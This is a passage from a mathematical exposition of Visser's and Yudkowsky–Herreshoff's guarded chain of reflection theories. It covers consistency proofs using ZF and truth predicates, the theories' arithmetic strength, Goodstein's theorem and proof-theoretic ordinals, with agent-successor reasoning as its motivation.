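The condition here is part of the definition of the axiom set, not part of each axiom. A machine tests the numbers up to n and admits an unconditional reflection axiom to V_n only if they all pass. In the other form, T_n always has the conditional axiom, and a proof removes the condition. Both forms have the same theorems because the test is a finite calculation. If the test succeeds, PA proves the condition, so the conditional axiom yields the unconditional one. If the test fails, PA refutes the condition, so the conditional axiom adds nothing to PA.

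Visser's test also covers all the numbers up to n, whereas ψ(n) concerns only n. Passing the test at n+1 requires passing it at n, so if we wrote his condition in front of each axiom, the condition would become stronger as n grew, making the clause weaker. Once the test fails, it fails for every later theory. If ZF were inconsistent, only finitely many of the V_n would have any reflection axioms, and the rest would be PA.

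A guard that tests each number separately can fail and then hold again, which is risky in general. With the guard "n ≠ 3", T_3 is PA and T_0 is PA+3, as in the toy chain. But PA proves that the guard holds for every n from 4 onwards, so T_4, T_5, T_6, ... form an unguarded chain and are all inconsistent. The inconsistency doesn't reach the earlier theories because T_3's own clause adds nothing.

The ZF guard cannot go wrong in this way. If there were one proof of a contradiction in ZF, there would be infinitely many, because repeating a line makes any proof longer. The guard would then fail infinitely often, and every T_n would be PA+j, where j is the distance from n to the next failure. PA can prove this.

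In fact, the two forms of the guard produce the same theories. We can derive this from Löb's theorem, in much the same way as the uniqueness theorem. Let E be the sentence

for every n, if no k < n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then T_n and V_n have the same theorems.

It is enough to show that PA proves "if PA proves E, then E". So we reason in PA, assume that PA proves E, and take a number n such that no k < n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

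1. Suppose that n itself codes such a proof. Then the soundness clause of T_n adds nothing to PA, and V_n has no reflection axioms. So both theories have the same theorems as PA.
2. Suppose that n does not code such a proof. Then no number below n+1 does, and PA proves this by calculation. Since PA also proves E, it proves that T_{n+1} and V_{n+1} have the same theorems.
3. In this second case, RFN(T_{n+1}) and RFN(V_{n+1}) are therefore equivalent in PA. T_n has the theorems of PA + RFN(T_{n+1}), and V_n is PA + RFN(V_{n+1}), so T_n and V_n have the same theorems.

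So E holds, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E outright. For each actual number n, PA can check that no smaller number codes a contradiction in ZF. PA therefore proves, for each n separately, that T_n and V_n have the same theorems, so one can use whichever is more convenient.

### Who found it first

Visser's preprint is dated April 1988, which gives him priority by 25 years. He wanted a case study of the "ungroundedness of provability-statements", a purpose unrelated to agents. His purpose also differed from that of Solomon Feferman and others, who had studied ascending hierarchies of reflection principles to find out what is implicit in mathematical reasoning.

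Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published their chain in 2013, and by the end of that year several people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were working on variants. In a note from the institute's December workshop, Fallenstein credits them with introducing the sequence, lists Jacob Hilton among the contributors to the earlier work, and does not mention Visser. Stiennon, at the same workshop, calls the chain a "waterfall" and the version without a guard the "naive waterfall". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff appear to have rediscovered the chain independently, prompted by a practical question about successors that Visser had not asked.

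## Why every theory in the chain is consistent

The guard blocks the two arguments that derived a contradiction from the unguarded chain, but other arguments might still derive one. Ruling this out requires a proof that T_0 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T_0 cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof must use principles that T_0 lacks. ZF has such principles, and the guard already refers to ZF.

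### A proof that starts from a contradiction in set theory

Łełyk and Walsh give a short proof, which they adapt from Visser. A comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), attributes essentially the same proof to Jacob Hilton. The first part of the proof works inside ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

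1. The guard fails at m, so the soundness clause of T_m adds nothing, and T_m has the same theorems as PA.
2. The guard holds at m−1, because m is the smallest number at which it fails. PA proves ψ(m−1) by calculation, so T_{m−1} has the theorems of PA + RFN(T_m). This is PA+1.
3. In the same way T_{m−2} is PA+2, T_{m−3} is PA+3, and after m steps T_0 is PA+m.
4. PA+m is consistent, so T_0 is consistent.

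Steps 3 and 4 both hide an induction. As in the toy chain, each step needs PA to prove the result of the one before, so for step 3 the statement to prove by induction on j is

PA proves that T_{m−j} and PA+j have the same theorems.

Suppose that this holds for some j below m. It is a Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, and we can continue the argument in PA. Since PA proves that T_{m−j} and PA+j have the same theorems, it also proves that their reflection principles are equivalent. PA also proves ψ(m−j−1), so T_{m−j−1} and PA+(j+1) have the same theorems. We derived this in PA, so PA proves that these two theories have the same theorems, which is the statement for j+1.

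Step 4 uses ZF, in which the natural numbers form a set and one can define truth in that set for arithmetical sentences. (Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition only in the language of arithmetic.) ZF can therefore carry out the earlier induction that shows every PA+k is sound. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no PA+k proves it.

ZF proves in a single theorem that PA+k is consistent for all k. If ZF is consistent, m cannot be any number we could write down, because for each such number ZF proves by calculation that it does not code a contradiction. The proof therefore needs the single theorem, since separate consistency proofs for k = 0, k = 1, k = 2 and so on would never reach m.

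So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent". Turned around, this is

if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

The rest of the proof takes place outside ZF. Suppose that T_0 is inconsistent. Then "T_0 is inconsistent" is a true Σ1 sentence, so ZF proves it. From this and the implication above, ZF proves its own consistency, so ZF is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, T_0 is consistent.

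The argument assumes that ZF is consistent and supposes ZF to be inconsistent only within a proof in ZF. The two assumptions don't conflict, because a consistent ZF cannot refute the supposition that it is inconsistent. Fallenstein uses the same method for a chain of consistency statements, where the theories below the first failure of the guard are PA + Con(PA), PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on, instead of PA+1 and PA+2.

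### The same proof with models

We can also use the supposition to build a model of T_0. If ZF is consistent, then ZF + ¬Con(ZF) is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it has a model. In this model, the smallest "code of a contradiction in ZF" is a nonstandard number m.

Everything that ZF proves holds in the model, including the four steps above. So in the model, T_0 has the same theorems as PA+m, and all of these are true of the natural numbers. The model's natural numbers include nonstandard ones, and its version of T_0 includes axioms of nonstandard length. But calculations with ordinary numbers have the same results in the model as outside it, so every actual axiom of T_0 is also an axiom of T_0 in the model. All the actual axioms therefore hold of the model's natural numbers, so T_0 has a model and is consistent.

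In this model of T_0, ZF is inconsistent, so the proof does not show that T_0 is true of the ordinary natural numbers. In fact, every theory in the chain proves the same false sentence.

### From the first theory to all the others

If ZF and T_0 are consistent, then every theory in the chain is consistent, by induction. Suppose T_n is consistent. Since ZF is consistent, the guard holds at n, so T_n proves RFN(T_{n+1}) and in particular Con(T_{n+1}). This is a Π1 sentence, and a consistent extension of PA proves no false Π1 sentences, because PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. So T_{n+1} is consistent.

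So if a theory is consistent, we can trust the Π1 sentences it proves. The same argument does not show that T_{n+1} is sound, even though T_n proves all of RFN(T_{n+1}), because most instances of the reflection principle are not Π1, and a consistent theory can prove false sentences of other forms.

The argument is about finite proofs, so PA can prove "if ZF is consistent, then every T_n is consistent". ZF can also prove that T_0 is consistent without assuming that ZF is consistent. The comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* states this result for ZFC and a related chain, and it holds here too. If ZF is inconsistent, T_0 is PA+m for some m, and ZF proves that this theory is consistent. If ZF is consistent, T_0 is consistent by the implication that PA proves.

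This doesn't remove the assumption altogether, since an inconsistent ZF would prove Con(T_0) even if it were false. But most mathematicians accept what ZF proves about numbers, so they need no additional assumption to accept that every theory in the chain is consistent.

### How strong the theory in the guard must be

The proof used very little set theory. Let C be the arithmetical sentence

for every k, PA+k is consistent.

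Any theory S with a mechanically checkable list of axioms can replace ZF in the guard, provided that S is consistent and proves C and everything that PA proves. As before, S proves that if S is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent, because T_0 is then PA+m for some m, and PA+m is consistent by C. If T_0 were inconsistent, S would prove that it is, and so S would prove its own consistency.

The weakest choice is PA + C. ZF proves that every PA+k is sound, which implies that C is true and that PA + C is consistent. So assuming that PA + C is consistent is much weaker than assuming that ZF is consistent, but it is still stronger than assuming C. If PA + C is consistent, C must be true, because C is a Π1 sentence and PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. But PA + C cannot prove its own consistency, so C does not imply, in PA, the consistency assumption we need.

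Łełyk and Walsh also assume little for their own chains, which start from an arbitrary theory T instead of PA. They require only that the theory in their guard has the strong form of consistency that each theory in the chain proves of the next, not that T is sound. Every sound T meets this condition, and their proof uses nothing else about T's soundness.

### Following an untrue theorem down the chain

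Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 proof starts from an assumed contradiction in T_0 and works down the chain, rather than starting at the first failure of the guard and working back up to T_0.

It uses a truth predicate, a new symbol True(x) that we add to the language of PA. The intended meaning is "x codes a true sentence of the original language". Since True does not apply to sentences that contain True, the liar paradox does not arise. Łełyk and Wcisło (2020), in *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth*, describe the usual axioms, which follow Tarski's account of how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts:

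- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
- "For some v, A(v)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for some number n.

Another axiom lets us replace a term with one of the same value. The other logical expressions need no axioms, because we can define them using "not", "or" and "for some". For any particular sentence A, we can prove "A is true if and only if A" by applying the axioms to the parts of A.

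The main step of the proof is this claim:

If T_n has an untrue theorem, then ψ(n) holds and T_{n+1} has an untrue theorem.

To prove it, take a proof in T_n whose last line is untrue, and consider the first untrue line.

1. This line does not follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The earlier lines are all true, and if A and "if A, then B" are true, the truth axioms imply that B is true.
2. It is not an axiom of logic or of PA, since all of these are true.
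3. So it belongs to the soundness clause of T_n. It has the form "if ψ(n), then for every x, if T_{n+1} proves φ(x), then φ(x)".
4. A conditional is untrue only if its condition is true and the rest is not. So ψ(n) holds, and for some x, T_{n+1} proves φ(x) although φ(x) is untrue. This φ(x) is the untrue theorem of T_{n+1}.

Suppose T_0 is inconsistent. Then it proves 0 = 1, which is untrue, so by the claim ψ(0) holds and T_1 has an untrue theorem. By the same claim, ψ(1) holds and T_2 has an untrue theorem. By induction, ψ(n) holds for every n, which means ZF is consistent.

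This is the same implication as before, "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". ZF proves it because ZF can define arithmetical truth and prove all the axioms for True. The proof then ends as before. If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF would prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency.

The descent from an untrue theorem of one theory to an untrue theorem of the next never leads to a contradiction, because every guard holds and every T_n does have an untrue theorem. In the finite stack PA+k, PA+(k−1), ..., PA, the same descent would reach an untrue theorem of PA after k steps. PA has no untrue theorems, so every theory in the finite stack is sound. The guarded chain has no last theory at which the descent could fail.

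The proof that T_0 is consistent uses the fact that "T_0 is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence, so ZF would prove it if it were true. The sentence "T_0 has an untrue theorem" is true but not Σ1, and ZF cannot prove it if ZF is consistent, because by the descent ZF would then prove its own consistency.

### The induction behind the descent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not state how much induction their proof requires. The amount matters because the truth axioms alone add no new arithmetical theorems to PA, which has induction axioms only for formulas in its original language. Łełyk and Wcisło write CT⁻ for PA with the truth axioms but no induction for formulas that contain True, and they cite a theorem of Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan that CT⁻ proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as PA. So CT⁻ does not prove Con(PA). The obvious argument for Con(PA) is that the axioms of PA are true,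 the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is not true. But this argument requires induction on the length of proofs for a formula that contains True, which CT⁻ lacks.

The descent uses such inductions in several places. One is the proof that all axioms of PA are true. PA has an induction axiom for each formula φ, and to show that they are all true we need induction for the formula "φ(x) is true". Another is the step that takes a proof with an untrue line and picks the first such line, which requires induction for "line i is untrue".

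A little induction is enough for both. A formula is bounded if each of its quantifiers ranges only over the numbers below some limit, as in "for some i less than b". CT_0 is CT⁻ with induction for bounded formulas that may contain True. Łełyk and Wcisło explain that CT_0 is equivalent to CT⁻ plus the single axiom "every theorem of PA is true". CT_0 therefore proves the main claim of the descent. If T_n proves an untrue sentence A, its proof uses finitely many axioms from the soundness clause, and PA proves that these axioms together imply A. This implication is true, so one of the axioms must be untrue.

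Proving the claim for every n requires more than bounded induction, because the induction is on the statement "T_n has an untrue theorem". This means that some number, with no bound on its size, codes a proof in T_n whose last line is not true. The formula has the Σ1 form, except that the condition on the number contains the predicate True.

The next theory up is CT_1, which *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) defines as CT⁻ with induction for Π1 formulas that may contain True. This is equivalent to induction for the corresponding Σ1 formulas, by the same argument as in ordinary arithmetic. CT_1 proves that every theorem of PA is true, so it is strong enough for the whole descent.

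CT_0 does not prove "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent". We can derive this from a result that Łełyk and Wcisło attribute to Kotlarski: an arithmetical sentence is a theorem of CT_0 if and only if it is a theorem of PA+k for some k. Suppose CT_0 did prove the sentence. It does not contain True, so some PA+k would also prove it. We now reason in PA+k + ¬Con(ZF).

1. ZF is inconsistent, so T_0 is consistent. It is PA+m, where m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF.
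2. No number up to k codes a contradiction in ZF, as PA can check. So m is greater than k, and T_0 contains PA+k.
3. ¬Con(ZF) is a Σ1 sentence, and in this theory it holds. So PA proves it, and T_0 does too.
4. T_0 therefore contains all of PA+k + ¬Con(ZF). Since T_0 is consistent, so is PA+k + ¬Con(ZF).

PA+k + ¬Con(ZF) would thus prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. PA+k would then prove Con(ZF). Since ZF proves everything that PA+k proves, ZF would also prove Con(ZF) and so be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, CT_0 cannot prove the implication, and the stronger induction is needed.

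CT_1 is still much weaker than ZF. A theorem of Kotlarski and Ratajczyk, which Łełyk and Wcisło also cite, describes the arithmetical theorems of CT_0 and CT_1 in terms of transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction to infinite ordinals. Let ε_0 be the smallest ordinal α such that ω^α = α, let ε_1 be the next one, and so on. The arithmetical theorems of CT_0 are those that follow from PA with transfinite induction up to ε_k for every natural number k. Those of CT_1 follow from PA with transfinite induction up to ε_{ω^k} for every k.

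CT_1 could therefore replace ZF in the guard, and the truth-predicate proof would show that T_0 is consistent if CT_1 is. The consistency of CT_1 is a stronger assumption than the first proof needs with PA + C in the guard, because CT_1 proves that C is true and therefore that PA + C is consistent.

### A chain of truth predicates

The first proof also applies when the truth predicates themselves form a descending chain. Tarski avoided the liar paradox by arranging languages in a hierarchy, where each truth predicate applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates are lower in it. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses the order, using predicates True_0, True_1, True_2, and so on. True_n applies to sentences that contain only truth predicates with an index larger than n, so there is no lowest predicate to start from.

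The post argues that the unrestricted version leads back to the unguarded chain of theories, and so is inconsistent, though its author had not checked the details. It then puts a guard on the axioms for True_n. In the comment that credits Hilton, the guard is that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The axioms are

if the guard holds at n, then for every x, φ(x) is true_n if and only if φ(x)

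for each formula φ that contains only predicates with an index above n.

The comment's proof that these axioms are consistent again starts by supposing, in ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. The guard fails from m onwards, so the axioms don't constrain True_m, True_{m+1} and the later predicates, and we can interpret these predicates as applying to nothing. We can then interpret True_{m−1} as truth for sentences whose only truth predicates are those from True_m onwards, then define True_{m−2}, and so on down to True_0. All the axioms hold of the ordinary natural numbers under this interpretation, so the theory is consistent. The rest of the proof is the same as for T_0.

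This guard covers all numbers up to n, as Visser's does. If it covered only n, some predicates after m might also need an interpretation, and there would be no obvious last one to start from.

The comment notes one gap, which arises if a formula can quantify over the index, as in "for some k, True_k applies to x". The symbols in such a formula don't by themselves show which predicates it depends on, so the restriction on φ needs a more careful definition, which the comment doesn't give. Even if the gap can be closed, the post shows that the theory is unsound, using a version of Yablo's paradox.

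### Putting the first theory in the guard

With the ZF guard, the proofs connect a contradiction in T_0 with a contradiction in ZF through what ZF would prove about T_0. If T_0 replaces ZF in the guard, as Fallenstein suggested, the two contradictions are the same and the proof is simpler. An inconsistent T_0 would be PA+n, where n is the smallest code of a contradiction in T_0, so PA+n would be inconsistent too. PA can carry out the induction behind this, which is the one from the first proof, so PA proves that if every PA+k is consistent (the sentence C), then T_0 is consistent. The proof needs no set theory and stays within the theory in which it began. It also doesn't use Gödel's second theorem, which was needed for the ZF guard because a contradiction in T_0 did not by itself make any guard fail.

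If C is true, all the guards hold, and PA proves each of them by calculation. Every T_n therefore proves RFN(T_{n+1}), and, as before, the consistency of T_0 implies the consistency of the later theories.

C is also necessary. Suppose that T_0 is consistent, so that all the guards hold, and take any number k. Each of the k steps up from T_k to T_0 adds a reflection principle, so T_0 contains PA+k, and PA+k is therefore consistent. PA can carry out this argument too, so for the chain with this guard, PA proves

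T_0 is consistent if and only if, for every k, PA+k is consistent.

No other guard lets us assume less than C. If a guard holds at every number and a machine can check it at each one, the same steps show that T_0 contains PA+k for every k. With ZF in the guard, we assumed that ZF was consistent, and with PA + C in the guard, we assumed the same of PA + C. Both assumptions imply C, but PA cannot derive either of them from C. A mathematician who has doubts about set theory but accepts that each PA+k is consistent can therefore still accept a chain in which every theory proves the soundness of the next.

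## What the theories prove about numbers

In the finite stack, each agent builds a successor with a strictly weaker theory, and after enough generations the agents have only PA. The theories in the guarded chain also get weaker at every step. But if ZF is consistent, which we assume from here on, none of them becomes as weak as PA, or even PA+1,000,000.

### Every theory contains every PA+k

T_0 contains PA+k because each of the k steps up from T_k to T_0 adds a reflection principle. Every T_n seems to contain PA+k for the same reason, since it is k steps up from T_{n+k}.

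This count passes over a detail. To get from RFN(T_{n+1}) to RFN(PA+k), T_n has to prove that T_{n+1} contains PA+k, and it isn't enough that this is true. PA+k has infinitely many axioms, so "T_{n+1} contains PA+k" is not a Σ1 sentence, and PA does not automatically prove such sentences when they are true. We therefore use induction on k to prove a stronger statement:

for every n, PA proves that T_n contains PA+k.

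For k = 0, PA proves this from the definition of the chain. Suppose the statement holds for k, and take any n.

1. PA proves that T_{n+1} contains PA+k. T_n extends PA, so T_n proves this too.
2. PA proves ψ(n) by calculation, so T_n proves RFN(T_{n+1}). With step 1, it proves RFN(PA+k).
3. Steps 1 and 2 depend only on the existence of two particular proofs in PA, which PA can verify. So PA proves that T_n proves RFN(PA+k), and therefore that T_n contains PA+(k+1).

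Since PA is sound, T_n really does contain PA+k.

For example, T_8 contains PA, so T_7 contains PA+1, T_6 contains PA+2 and T_5 contains PA+3. The same steps starting from T_1,000,008 show that T_1,000,005 contains PA+3. The argument works for an agent at any position in the chain, because there are always k more theories after its own.

PA proves these facts for one k at a time, but it does not prove "for every k, T_0 contains PA+k". Suppose it did. Reasoning in PA, suppose also that ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF. Then T_0 is PA+m, as in the consistency proof, and it would also contain PA+(m+1). So PA+m would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. PA would thus prove that if every PA+k is consistent, so is ZF. But ZF proves that every PA+k is consistent, so ZF would prove its own consistency.

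### Goodstein's theorem

PA+1 already proves a theorem about ordinary numbers that PA cannot prove. Reuben Goodstein published it in 1944. Take a number and write it in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, and their exponents, and so on. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue, raising the base by one each time. Goodstein's theorem is that this sequence always reaches 0.

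Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2^2, the first step gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. In base 3 this is 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2, so the next number is 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than a hundred million digits.

The proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal. The numbers 4, 26, 41, 60 and 83 then become

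ω^ω, ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω^2·2 + ω·2, ω^2·2 + ω + 5.

Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals keep descending even while the numbers grow. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the sequence of numbers must reach 0.

All these ordinals are below ε_0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using transfinite induction up to ε_0, so by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove that this induction is valid. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) reports that Goodstein's paper was originally called "A note on Gentzen's theorem", and argues that Goodstein could easily have obtained a statement that PA cannot prove. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the theorem about bases that go up by one. Their proof and Cichon's shorter one from 1983 still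 depend on Gentzen's work, as *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) points out.

PA+1 does prove Goodstein's theorem. For any particular starting number a, the ordinals in the sequence stay below some tower of ω's, whose height depends on a. Gentzen's methods give a proof in PA of induction up to any such tower. If PA proves induction up to an ordinal α for all formulas, it also proves induction up to ω^α for all formulas, but each use of this step requires induction for a more complicated formula. There is thus a separate proof for each height, and no single proof in PA covers them all. But PA can verify the method that produces these proofs, so PA proves

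for every a, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence starting from a reaches 0.

Taking φ(x) to be "the Goodstein sequence starting from x reaches 0", the reflection principle for PA then gives Goodstein's theorem. So PA+1 proves the theorem, and so does every T_n.

An agent needs this same inference to justify its successor. Every agent in the chain can rely on a program that works only if every Goodstein sequence ends. An agent that uses only PA cannot, although it can confirm for any particular starting number, such as 4, that the sequence reaches 0.

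### The first theory contains all the others

Each theory also contains the next one, for the same reason as in the finite stack. If T_{n+1} proves φ, then T_n proves that it does, so by RFN(T_{n+1}), T_n also proves φ. So T_0 contains every theorem of every theory in the chain.

The containment is strict. T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}), but T_{n+1} is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not.

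In an online discussion, a commenter argued that this makes the chain useless, because an AI could only work with a computable sequence of computable theories, and any such sequence can be collapsed into a single theory. Fallenstein agreed that T_0 is the union of all the theories but rejected the conclusion. If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use T_1, it would also be a reason not to use T_0, since T_0 + Con(T_0) is stronger still, and the same would apply to PA and every other sound theory. Fallenstein also pointed out that an agent that uses T_0 can construct an agent that uses T_1, but not another that uses T_0.

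The second point seems decisive to the extent that the chain is about successors. An agent has no reason to prefer T_1 to T_0 for its own proofs. But T_0 does not prove RFN(T_0), so the collapse does not provide a theory that an agent could both use and pass on to a successor.

The commenter also doubted that T_0 contains the other theories unless they are sound. If T_n is sound, the implication "if T_{n+1} proves φ, then φ" is true, but the commenter asked why T_n should prove φ if T_n isn't sound. Fallenstein answered with the argument given above, which never assumes that anything T_n or T_{n+1} proves is true. It requires only that PA can check proofs in T_{n+1}, which could fail if the axioms of T_{n+1} were not computable.

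Soundness matters here because, as Fallenstein notes, the 2013 theories are consistent but unsound. In the discussion, Fallenstein did not recommend literally using an unsound theory, and gave the same reply about a chain of sound theories where each proves only that the next is consistent.

### Counting down from a number that does not exist

We can say exactly how much an agent loses at each step, because each theory has a simple description of itself. By an argument from Löb's theorem, every T_n proves the false sentence that ZF is inconsistent. So T_n proves that there is a smallest code, m, of a contradiction in ZF. No ordinary number fits this description, but we can still use m in proofs in T_n.

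PA can carry out the induction from the consistency proof, which counts up from T_m to T_0, and it can check that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. So for each n, T_n proves

T_n has the same theorems as PA+(m−n).

T_0 proves that it is PA+m, T_1 proves that it is PA+(m−1), and T_1,000,000 proves that it is PA+(m−1,000,000). Each T_n also proves that m is greater than 10, 1,000,000, and any other number we can specify, so the countdown never reaches PA, or any PA+k, at a theory with an ordinary index.

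The description also gives a new set of axioms for T_n that does not mention the chain:

PA + "ZF is inconsistent" + RFN(PA+(m−n−1)).

T_n proves all of these axioms, because it proves RFN(T_{n+1}) and proves that T_{n+1} has the same theorems as PA+(m−n−1). Conversely, these axioms imply RFN(T_{n+1}), because PA proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_{n+1} has the same theorems as PA+(m−n−1). RFN(T_{n+1}) implies every axiom in the soundness clause of T_n.

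Pakhomov and Walsh define a related sequence directly in this form. The nth sentence states that p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in a fragment of PA, and that one can iterate a restricted reflection principle p−n times. They explain that they want p to be nonstandard so that there is room to descend.

A successor can prove less than the agent that built it. T_n proves that PA+(m−n−1) is sound, but T_{n+1} proves this only for PA+(m−n−2). T_{n+1} cannot even prove that PA+(m−n−1) is consistent, since it would then prove its own consistency. The lost statements are about m or imply statements about m, and no theorem of any PA+k is lost.

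The theories also have theorems in common that no PA+k proves. Let h be half of m, rounded down. For any n, PA can check that no number up to 2n+2 codes a contradiction in ZF. So T_n proves that m is greater than 2n+2, and therefore that m−n−1 is at least h. Since T_n proves the soundness of PA+(m−n−1), it proves the soundness of PA+h too. Every theory in the chain thus proves

if ZF is inconsistent, then PA+h is consistent.

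This sentence is true, though only because ZF is consistent. No PA+k proves it. Suppose some PA+k did, and let T be the theory PA+k + ¬Con(ZF). Then T would prove that PA+h is consistent. T also proves that h is greater than k and, since ¬Con(ZF) is a Σ1 sentence, that PA proves ¬Con(ZF). So T proves that PA+h contains T, and it would thus prove its own consistency. T would then be inconsistent, so PA+k would prove Con(ZF), which is impossible because ZF contains PA+k.

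### Ordinals as a measure of strength

A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal measures its strength by how far it can prove transfinite induction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that all the T_n have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, the limit of the ordinals of the theories PA+k. Whether this is correct depends on what counts as proving induction up to an ordinal.

The ordinals of PA and the theories PA+k are well known. PA proves induction up to every ordinal below ε_0, but not up to ε_0, so its ordinal is ε_0. PA also proves that it can prove induction up to each ordinal below ε_0. The reflection principle for PA therefore gives induction up to ε_0, by the same inference that gave Goodstein's theorem. From there, the step from α to ω^α leads to ω^(ε_0+1), then to ω raised to that power, and so on. The limit of these is ε_1, which is therefore the ordinal of PA+1. In general, the ordinal of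 PA+k is ε_k, and the limit of these ordinals is ε_ω.

These values all have the form ε_α. Walsh (2022), in *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering*, notes that the same holds for every extension of ACA_0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that has the same arithmetical theorems as PA. This is because ACA_0 proves that if an ordering of type α is well-founded, so is the corresponding ordering of type ω^α. The ordinal of a theory that contains ACA_0 therefore cannot lie strictly between two neighbouring ordinals of that form.

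### The usual measure fails for the chain

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) gives the most common definition of a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. The ordinal is the supremum of the lengths of the well-orderings that the theory proves to be well-founded, counting only those that a primitive recursive program (a simple kind of program) can compute. An ordering is well-founded if every nonempty set of its elements has a least element.

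PA has no variables for sets, so it cannot express this. The usual remedy is to add a variable X for an arbitrary set of numbers, along with induction axioms for the formulas that contain X. We can build the guarded chain in this larger language the same way, adding soundness clauses for the new formulas.

The measure cannot be simplified by considering only the sets that arithmetical formulas define and requiring a proof of transfinite induction for each such formula, because PA would then already have the largest possible value. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2024) reports that for every length a computable well-ordering can have, there is an artificial well-ordering of that length along which PA proves induction for all arithmetical formulas.

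With the variable X, PA has the ordinal ε_0, as it should, but the theories T_n have the largest possible ordinal. Let R be any computable well-ordering of numbers, and let R* be R without the numbers z for which some k ≤ z codes a contradiction in ZF.

1. ZF is consistent, so we have not removed anything. R* is the same ordering as R and has the same length.
2. T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. So T_n proves that R* contains only numbers below m, which means that it is finite.
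3. PA proves that every linear ordering of finitely many numbers is well-founded. So T_n proves that R* is well-founded.

(If T_n does not prove that R is a linear ordering, we can also remove every z for which R fails to be a linear ordering of the numbers up to z. This again removes nothing, and it makes the linearity of R* provable.)

The supremum is therefore ω_1^CK, the first ordinal that is not the length of any computable well-ordering. It is far larger than ε_ω. The 2013 remark is correct that all the T_n have the same ordinal, but by this measure that ordinal is not the limit of the ordinals of the theories PA+k.

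The value also gives no information about the chain, because the proof used only that T_n extends PA and proves ¬Con(ZF). The theory PA + ¬Con(ZF) has the same ordinal, though it doesn't prove Con(PA). By contrast, adding the true sentence Con(ZF) makes PA much stronger, since PA + Con(ZF) proves that every PA+k is consistent, but as Beklemishev and Pakhomov mention, it leaves the ordinal at ε_0.

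Theorems that keep the ordinal below ω_1^CK exclude cases like T_n by assumption. The theorem in Walsh's *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) requires that the theory prove no false sentence of the form "for every set X, ...", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. Because X need not appear in the rest, this form includes all arithmetical sentences, and proving ¬Con(ZF) violates the condition.

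Logicians have used similar cut-offs before. Pohlers's *Infinitary proof theory* presents a construction by Lev Beklemishev that relies on a well-ordering becoming finite, and so provably well-founded, when one keeps only the part below a given number. Beklemishev uses it to find a well-ordering of any computable length that is of little use for consistency proofs. A weak arithmetic does not prove Con(PA) even when we add the statement that no primitive recursive sequence descends forever in this ordering.

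### Measured along one fixed notation

The ordering R* is artificial, because its definition refers to contradictions in ZF. We can exclude such orderings by choosing one notation for ordinals in advance and using it for every theory. The standard notation here uses sums of powers of ω, with exponents written the same way, and extra symbols for ε_0, ε_1, ε_2 and so on. A theory's ordinal is then the supremum of the ordinals α in this notation for which the theory proves transfinite induction up to α for every arithmetical formula. This definition no longer needs the variable X.

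Nobody has found a general definition of a natural notation, and Beklemishev and Pakhomov describe this as a well-known open problem. They give an example due to Georg Kreisel that shows why some restriction is needed even for very short orderings. Kreisel's ordering puts the numbers in their usual order, but reverses the order of those beyond the first code of a contradiction in some theory T. If T is consistent, this is the usual ordering, with length ω. But induction along it proves that T is consistent, because a contradiction would create an infinite descent. So if we measured T by the shortest ordering that suffices to prove its consistency, every consistent theory would have the ordinal ω. For the ordinals needed here, however, the notation described earlier is uncontroversial.

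With this notation fixed, PA+k has the ordinal ε_k, and every T_n has the ordinal ε_ω. The ordinal of T_n is at least ε_ω because T_n contains every PA+k. To establish that it is no larger, we need to show that T_n does not prove induction up to ε_ω. Since T_0 contains every other T_n, it is enough to show this for T_0.

The proof uses a theorem of Ulf Schmerl. Let W_0 be a weak arithmetic with finitely many axioms, and for each ordinal β in the notation, let W_β be W_0 together with Con(W_γ) for every γ below β. As Pakhomov and Walsh state it, the theorem implies that PA+k proves the same Π1 sentences as W_β with β = ε_k. A weak arithmetic can prove this for all k at once. Since 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence, PA proves that PA+k is consistent if and only if the corresponding W_β is.

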